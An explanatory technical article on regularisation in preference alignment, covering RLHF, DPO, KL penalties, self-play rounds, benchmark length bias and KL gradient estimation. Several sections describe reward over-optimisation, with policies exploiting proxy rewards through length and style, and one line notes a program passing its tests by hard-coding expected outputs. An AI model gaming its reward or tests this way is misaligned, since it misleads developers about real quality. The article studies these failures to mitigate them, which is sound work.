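# Regularisation in self-play alignment of language models: RLHF, direct preference optimisation and the KL penalty

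## Preference data, reference models and self-play

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers tune a language model towards answers that people prefer. One standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate model to score answers and then tunes the language model to score well. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on human comparisons of answers. Both include a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier, trusted model, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Self-play methods keep this setup and have the model supply some or all of the answers it trains on, over repeated rounds. They need fewer human comparisons, but each extra round can move the model further from the trusted one.

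### From text prediction to preference pairs

A language model begins as a predictor of the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text mostly from the web. Such a model does not reliably answer questions. When asked for the capital of France, it may continue with a list of more questions about capitals, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by continuing training on prompts paired with good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers count the error only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. Early recipes used roughly ten thousand examples; Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

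Researchers call the language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy π assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution over possible answers y, written π(y | x). Because the model produces an answer token by token, π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities. DPO and the KL penalty both depend on this calculation, which anyone with access to the model can do for any answer, including one written by a person or another model.

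SFT trains a model on good answers but doesn't teach it which of two passable answers is better. A preference pair provides this information by labelling one answer to a prompt as chosen and another as rejected. "Chosen" means only that the answer was preferred to the other. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, or both right, and the pair can still be useful. People also find it much easier to pick the better answer than to write one.

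Preference pairs are expensive. Lambert describes a "smaller" contract with a data vendor that cost around $500,000 and ran for six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away. Pairs also become less useful as the model changes, because the most useful comparisons are between answers from the model in training or a closely related one. A team that trains in several stages may therefore have to buy new pairs at each stage. Self-play is largely an attempt to avoid this expense.

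### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting a reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

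The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves the result unchanged. The derivation of DPO relies on this cancellation. The formula also ranks all answers to a prompt from worst to best, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Measured preferences may not fit such a ranking, as Lambert notes, and for this reason some self-play methods use win probabilities instead of scores.

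### KL divergence in both directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over answers drawn from P, of how much more probable P makes each answer than Q does, on a log scale. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. People call it "KL distance", but it is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value.

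The penalty measures how far the policy is from a reference model. Reverse KL is KL(policy || reference), the usual penalty in RLHF. Forward KL is KL(reference || policy). Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each and C a probability of 0.02. The table compares the reference model with two policies, using natural logarithms.

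| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops B, an answer the reference finds likely | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Takes up C, an answer the reference finds unlikely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

For the policy that drops B, the reverse KL is 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.49) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.49) = 0.66 − 0.04 = 0.62. C contributes nothing, since its probability has not changed. The forward KL is 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.97) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01) = −0.33 + 1.91 = 1.57. The forward KL is larger mainly because it weights B's log ratio by the reference's probability of producing B, 0.49, while the reverse KL weights it by the policy's probability, 0.01. If the policy stopped producing B completely and moved the remaining probability to A, the forward KL would be infinite and the reverse KL only 0.68.

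A reverse KL penalty is large when the policy favours answers that are very unlikely under the reference model, and fairly small when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's answers. A forward KL penalty does the opposite. The reverse penalty is also easy to estimate, because RLHF already samples answers from the policy during training. The estimate is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, averaged over those answers.

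### Over-optimisation and what regularisation does about it

A reward model approximates human preferences from a finite number of comparisons, so a policy pushed hard enough towards high scores will produce answers that the model overrates. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new prompts by the same measure it was trained on. An over-optimised model may still score well on new prompts even though its answers have become worse. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones. DPO can also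 be over-optimised, although it has no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists length and style among the shortcuts that models exploit under both RLHF and DPO.

The effect is hard to observe with human raters because asking them at every step is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence from the initial policy grew. The gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then flattened or fell.

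The point at which further optimisation stops helping depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the true gain that grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, the useful budget grows slowly with data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles it, and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely (R² of 97% to 99%). However, the gold standard is itself a model, and the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution, so the shape of the law deserves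 more trust than its constants.

In statistics, regularisation means adding a term to the objective that penalises extreme solutions. In alignment, the term is usually β × KL(policy || reference), which is subtracted from the reward during training. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty doesn't measure the quality of answers, so using it assumes that the reference model is decent and that the learned reward is most reliable near the answers the reference would give.

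### Which model the penalty points to

With one round of training, the reference is the base model, meaning the model from which alignment starts, normally the product of SFT. (Lambert and many other practitioners use "base model" only for the pretrained model before any fine-tuning.) With several rounds, the reference can either remain the base model throughout or be the model produced by the previous round.

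A penalty towards the previous round's model limits how far the policy moves in each round, while a penalty towards the base model limits how far it moves in total. For example, if the base model answers in a certain style 10% of the time, three rounds of self-play might raise this to 30%, 60% and 85%. The reverse KL from each round's model to the one before is 0.15, 0.19 and 0.15, which looks like modest, steady progress. But the reverse KL from the final policy to the base model is 1.55, about three times the sum of the steps. Because the total divergence can be much larger than this sum, a run can pass a check on every step and still end far from the base model.

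Whether it is bad for the policy to move far from the base model depends on why it moved. If the base model was weak, moving far from it may be right, and a strong penalty towards it would hold back improvement. If the policy was following errors in its training signal, a penalty towards the previous round's model would let those errors carry over into the next round. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) penalise distance from both models at once in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*.

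### Two families of self-play

Self-play comes from game theory. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. In language-model training, the opponent is a model, or a mixture of earlier models, whose answers the current model is trained to beat. The methods fall into two families, depending on where those competing answers come from.

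Self-play against human-written answers takes each prompt from an SFT dataset and labels the human-written answer as chosen and the opponent's answer as rejected. The main example is SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method presumes that the human-written answer is better, so it needs no judge to compare the two. But the model can learn nothing more from the pairs once its answers are indistinguishable from the dataset's. Where the model already writes better than the dataset, the method labels the worse answer as chosen.

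In self-play scored by a judge, the model writes all the competing answers and a judge, usually another language model, decides which is better or estimates the probability that one beats the other. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses this approach. These methods need prompts but no human-written answers, so their performance isn't limited by a dataset. However, they are fully exposed to over-optimisation because the judge is a proxy for human preferences.

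### The benchmarks and their limits

Most experiments on regularised self-play report results on four benchmarks. Three of them use a model as judge.

| Benchmark | Content | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Multi-turn conversations in eight areas, from writing to mathematics | A judge model grades each answer |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | Six existing tests: ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MMLU | Comparison with fixed correct answers |
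| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single instructions | GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models | A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's, in both orders |

The leaderboard's tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic avoid the biases of a judge, but they are weak evidence of whether people would like the answers. They are most useful for detecting lost abilities, for instance when a model has become more agreeable but worse at arithmetic.

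Model judges strongly favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers, for which the win rate is 50% by construction. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most places under the correction, which is consistent with the suspicion that some of their earlier gains came from writing longer answers.

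Length control reduces length bias in win rates but does not fully resolve it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the target length given to an 8-billion-parameter model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. Even so, a difference of two or three points between two self-play methods means little unless their answers are similar in length.

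Benchmark results are also noisy. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* and calculated the share of model pairs for which each benchmark gives non-overlapping confidence intervals. For twenty leading models of April 2024, the share was 87.4% on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% on MT-Bench. They were comparing their own benchmark with others, but the gap to MT-Bench is too wide to blame on that. Noise matters in self-play because successive rounds produce closely related models, which are harder to tell apart than twenty models from different laboratories.

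All four benchmarks are also old. Lambert places MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in an "early chat-phase" of evaluation, since superseded by tests of many skills and then by tests of hard reasoning and tool use. The four benchmarks can still show which of two penalties works better on the same small model under the same judge, but they are poor evidence about current frontier models. They are weaker still when the judge that supplied the training signal resembles the judge that scores the benchmark.

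## How the KL penalty works in RLHF

RLHF applies the KL penalty when training the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. The earlier step, fitting the reward model, does not use the penalty.

### The objective

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a complete answer y. They train the model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

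The reward model then stays fixed while the policy trains by reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely. The traditional algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far the policy can move in a single update. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x)),

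where π_ref is the reference model and the average runs over prompts and the policy's own answers.

Implementations usually spread the penalty over the tokens of the answer, since the log-ratio of policy to reference for the whole answer is a sum of token log-ratios:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)].

The training code subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward at each token, and adds the reward model's score at the last token. If the policy writes a 200-token answer whose log-ratio averages 0.05 per token, the total is 10 nats (units of natural logarithm), and with β = 0.1 the answer loses one point of reward. Small departures at every token can therefore reduce the reward as much as one large departure, and a long answer has more tokens over which they can add up.

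### The best policy in closed form

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and DPO and several self-play methods start from it. Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives

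RLHF with a KL penalty trains a policy π to maximise its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. If we define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one, then r(y) = β log Z + β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)]. Substituting this into the objective gives
Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]
= β log Z + β Σ π(y) log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]
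= β log Z − β KL(π || π*).
Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π = π*, so π* maximises the objective.

The reference policy cancels in the last step. Since β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, the objective is largest only when π = π*. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the identity for any score, including a win rate, so it also applies to methods that use a judge instead of a reward model.

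For any two answers y₁ and y₂, the odds of y₁ over y₂ under the solution π* are the odds under the reference multiplied by exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). Halving β squares that factor. An answer with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π*, however high its score.

No one can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer, so PPO only approaches π* through repeated small updates. Researchers can also approximate π* by reweighting samples. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers per test prompt from the reference model and weighted each one by its exponentiated proxy score. Their results for this method, and for picking the best of many samples, therefore describe nearly ideal optimisation of the proxy, not a policy trained with PPO.

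### A worked example

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers: A is bland, B is good, and C looks impressive but is wrong. The reward model scores A and B correctly but greatly overrates C.

| Answer | Reference probability | Learned reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | −1 |

The closed form gives the best policy for each β. With β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.60 × e⁰ = 0.60, 0.38 × e¹ = 1.03 and 0.02 × e² = 0.15. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.78, gives probabilities of 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08.

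| β | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.73 | −0.48 | 2.52 |

As β falls, the learned reward rises at every step, but the true reward rises to about 0.50 and then drops well below its starting value. At first the policy mostly shifts probability from A to B, where the reward model is right. C starts at odds of 1 to 19 against B, and with β = 1 its one-point lead in learned reward only improves those odds to about 1 to 7. With β = 0.25 the same lead multiplies the starting odds by e⁴, or about 55, and C becomes almost three times as likely as B.

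The penalty limits C's probability only because C is rare under the reference. It would limit an excellent answer just as much if the reference produced that answer equally rarely. No value of β raises the true reward much above 0.50 in this example, although a policy that always answered B would score 1. Someone who saw only the learned reward could not tell which row of the table was best.

### Gao and colleagues' measurements

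*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is still the standard measurement of this rise and fall, although its models are from the GPT-3 generation. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, stood in for human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

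With d = √KL, where KL is the reverse KL from the initial policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. (The original notation is α and β, but this β is not the penalty weight.) A larger b makes the decline earlier and steeper. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

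Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores held up longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no explicit reward model, so the rise and fall occurs without one too.

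Surprisingly, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference, not on the weight of the KL penalty. A heavier penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping training early would have done. At any given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. This is roughly what the closed form implies, because π* has the highest *learned* reward available at its distance from the reference, with no guarantee about the true reward. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

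I would not read this as proof that the penalty is useless.

The comparison used one policy size and one proxy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on each update stayed on throughout and slowed KL growth, so even the runs with no KL penalty had some regularisation.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing algorithms. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one training method may be quite wrong for another.

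"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also calculates the effect of training in rounds. Suppose developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model before each of k rounds, and each round covers a distance d/k, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), for a total of d(a − b log d + b log k), which is b d log k more than a single round over the same distance. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds, which is at least plausible. In the earlier example of a style that spreads from 10% to 85% of answers in three rounds, the distances for the three steps sum to 1.22, and the total distance measured directly is 1.25. The calculation also assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first one was near the base model. Self-play against one fixed judge doesn't satisfy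 that assumption, so the calculation doesn't predict the extra gain there.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Gao and colleagues point out that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. The gold score fell instead, so the errors must have had some other structure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out for which error structures a KL penalty can work.

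"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the learned reward as the true utility V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability P(Y > y) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sy) P(Y > y) goes to infinity for every s > 0. The paper's central theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference below the limit.

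Suppose the policy copies the reference, except that with probability 10/t it produces answers with a reward above some threshold t. Those answers alone add at least about 10 to the average reward. When they are very rare under the reference, the KL is about (10/t) × log [(10/t) / P(reward > t)], so it depends on how quickly P(reward > t) shrinks as t grows.

| Chance of a reward above t | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
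| --- | --- | --- |
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | about 10 | about 10 |

At t = 1,000,000, the heavy-tailed policy differs from the reference in only one answer in 100,000. If the extreme scores come from errors, its average quality is about the same as the base model's, even though its learned reward is enormous. Raising β does not help, because with a heavy-tailed reward, Z in the closed form is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

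If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, the result reverses. As β shrinks, the true utility of the best policy grows without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true utility, as the three-answer example shows. Its errors are 0, 0 and 3, so they have no heavy tail, but the true reward still collapses because the largest error falls on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

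They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for random token sequences looked light-tailed for the smaller model and ambiguous for the larger one. A search for sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and only two reward models were tested.

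The theorem shows only that bad low-KL policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase reward and KL together than to find one. Bounding the reward removes the problem but may create another. In their example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. For current reward models, the dependence between error and quality seems to be the more pressing problem.

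### Penalising unfamiliar tokens

A KL penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference model, but a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those in its own training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalise departures from that data directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*.

Dai and colleagues' reward model keeps its next-token layer alongside the scoring layer, and is trained jointly to rank the answers in each preference pair and predict their tokens. The predicted probabilities indicate which tokens the preference data support at each point in an answer. During reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the reward to expect from each partial answer, and the method assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token. For a policy that uses only supported tokens, all other values stay the same.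 Dai and colleagues prove that training under this rule improves steadily towards the best supported policy. The proof counts a token as unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero. Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, so a working version needs a cut-off, and results may depend on where it is set.

To check whether support tracks reliability, the study paired answers generated during RLHF with answers from the initial model and compared how the proxy and a gold model ranked each pair. The two rankings matched for 75.91% of pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

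The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, 30,000 relabelled pairs, proxies of 0.77, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The comparison methods included PPO with and without a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward, and two ways of combining four reward models. Most of these methods over-optimised the proxy reward. Under the new method, the gold reward rose throughout training with all three proxies, and kept rising at KL distances where it had begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty.

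If the preference data in the three-answer example contained nothing like C, the method would rule C out. The policy could then move all the way to B for a true reward of 1, twice what any KL penalty achieves. If the data did contain answers like C and the reward model had learned to overrate them, the method would change nothing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a new kind of prompt may have no supported answers. Their gold standard is also a model, and its labels vary less than human preferences do.

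### Estimating and differentiating the penalty

Training code has to estimate the KL from a few sampled answers. Three common estimates use the log-ratio L = log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] of a sampled answer, and John Schulman popularised two of them in an informal note. The table applies all three to the example policy for β = 1, whose true KL is 0.17. The last column gives the penalty that results, on average, when code differentiates the estimate as a loss.

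| Estimate | A | B | C | Average | Effective penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | −0.58 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 0.17 | None |
| L + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.17 | Forward KL |
| L²/2 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.19 | Reverse KL |

The plain log-ratio gives the right KL divergence on average, but it is noisy and can be negative for a single answer. Half the squared log-ratio is slightly biased. The version with the added ratio has the same average as the plain log-ratio and usually less noise, so it looks best as an estimate.

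The last column comes from *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025). Changing the policy's parameters affects the KL by changing both each answer's log-ratio and the mix of answers that the policy samples. Automatic differentiation of an estimate, applied to answers already sampled, captures only the change in log-ratios. For the plain log-ratio, the resulting gradient averages to zero because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. A developer could therefore plot an accurate KL curve during training while the penalty only added noise. The half-square gives the correct gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL.

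The low-noise estimate instead gives the gradient of the forward KL, which only weakly penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the best policy under a forward penalty produces C 35% of the time and has a true reward of about 0.01, compared with 8% and 0.50 under the intended reverse penalty. The same β doesn't give the two divergences equal strength, so the size of the gap is partly an artefact. However, a developer who set β = 1 for a reverse penalty would still get the forward-penalty result.

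Tang and Munos trace such losses to open-source training libraries and to the published pseudocode of GRPO, an alternative to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. They also describe an error in losses that treat each token separately. These losses omit an early token's effect on the contexts the policy meets later, and so on the later penalties. A correct gradient weights each token by the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. The older practice of subtracting the penalty from the reward can produce this weighting if the algorithm credits each token with the penalties that follow it. According to Tang and Munos, the mistakes matter most when the KL is large, so they may have little effect on a run that stays near its reference.

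*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise differently, by calculating the exact KL at each position instead of estimating it from the single token the policy sampled. This is possible because a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. The paper derives an unbiased gradient estimate from this calculation.

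### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics problems with known answers, or code with tests, a program can check the result and return a reward of 1 or 0. Some developers who train on such rewards weaken or drop the KL penalty. A main reason usually given for the penalty is that a learned reward becomes unreliable away from the reference model, but these rewards aren't learned. A reward between 0 and 1 also can't have a heavy tail.

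The closed form also shows that a strong penalty can hold back learning on hard problems. With a 0/1 reward, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, β = 1 raises that only to 2.7%. Reaching 50% requires β of about 0.22, and β = 0.1 gives more than 99%. Reasoning training often targets such problems, so the policy must be able to move far from the reference. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because the training system no longer runs the reference model on every answer.

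An intermediate option is to keep a KL term but measure it from a different model. Large training systems often generate answers with a copy of the policy that is a few updates old. Zhang measures the KL from that copy, which removes the need for a separate reference model. Like a penalty towards the previous round's model, this does not limit the total distance from the base model.

Removing the penalty can reduce the variety of correct answers even when the checker is accurate. With the penalty, the closed-form solution preserves the relative probabilities that correct answers had under the reference. Without it, a policy that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that produces several, so nothing in the objective prevents this loss. Checkers can also be incomplete, as when a program passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Most self-play alignment deals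 with open-ended conversation, which has no such checker, so the original reason for the penalty still applies there.

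## How DPO builds the KL penalty into its loss

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They found that the closed-form solution for the best policy lets developers fit the reward model and train the policy in one stage, instead of the two used in RLHF. Each reward function has a best policy, and each policy that covers the same answers as the reference policy is the best one for some reward function. Developers can therefore fit the reward function to the preference pairs by adjusting the policy.

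### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the closed-form solution π*, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute the normalising constant Z(x), so this formula cannot score a single answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, β log Z(x) cancels:

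r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a person prefers y_w is σ of this difference. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

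This is the usual reward-model loss, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. That quantity is the implicit reward.

The earlier three-answer example shows how log Z cancels. With β = 1, the best policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08, compared with 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 under the reference. The implicit rewards are therefore −0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. The learned rewards were 0 and 1, so each implicit reward is lower by log Z, which is 0.58, and the difference between A and B is still 1.

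For each pair of answers in the dataset, the training code computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −118, and after some training the policy gives them −117 and −125. The log-ratios are 3 and −7, and the difference between them, which the rest of this section calls the gap, is 10. With β = 0.1, the fitted probability of the recorded choice is σ(1), or 73%. The loss for this pair is now 0.31, down from the 0.69 that every pair has at the start of training. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training begins.

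### What β does in DPO

In RLHF, β multiplies a KL divergence that the training code estimates from answers the policy generates during training. DPO generates no answers and computes no KL estimate while training. Instead, β sets how large a gap the policy needs to fit a given preference. If a share p of people prefer the chosen answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of log [p/(1 − p)] / β. Doubling β halves that gap and so keeps the policy closer to the reference.

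The same effect appears in the gradient. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β σ(−β × gap). With β = 0.1, the σ factor starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.27 at a gap of 10 and 0.01 at a gap of 46. With β = 0.5, it drops to 0.007 at a gap of 10. A larger β therefore makes updates on a pair fade sooner, but they never change direction, whereas in RLHF the penalty eventually outweighs the reward and pushes the policy back.

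The loss also depends only on the answers in the pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the example of a prompt with three possible answers, where one person preferred the first to the second and another preferred the reverse. If the reference gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

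Suppose the reference probabilities of three answers are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A policy with probabilities 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has a reverse KL of 0.02, while one with 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 has a reverse KL of 3.8. If the data compare only the first two answers, both policies have the same DPO loss. An RLHF penalty would distinguish them immediately, because the second policy would keep producing the third answer and incur a large penalty. DPO's derivation avoids this problem only by assuming that comparisons cover all the answers. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of them, so many policies can fit the same pairs equally well.

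### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Azar and colleagues (2023) identified a different weakness, which affects even the answers in the dataset. DPO's target gap grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty. With β = 0.1, the target is about 22 for a 90% preference and about 46 for a 99% preference. For a 100% preference, it is infinite whatever the value of β.

This is the usual case, because most datasets record a single judgement per pair. A pair that one annotator labelled once looks like a 100% preference, even if a third of people would have chosen the other answer. The loss on that pair then keeps falling until the rejected answer has no probability. In practice, the gap stays finite because developers stop training after an epoch or so and because the model cannot adjust each pair independently of the others. The learning rate and the length of training therefore help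 keep the model close to the reference model, a role the derivation assigns to β.

A gap of 22 multiplies the odds between two complete answers by about 3.5 billion, but this is less extreme than it sounds because it averages only about 0.1 per token if the answers are 200 tokens long. However, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing beyond 22.

RLHF also fits its reward model to single labels, and with enough training the model's scores would diverge too. But the reward model is a separate network that developers can stop training early. Once they freeze it, its scores are finite, and β limits how far the policy moves in response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even the chosen answers with almost no probability.

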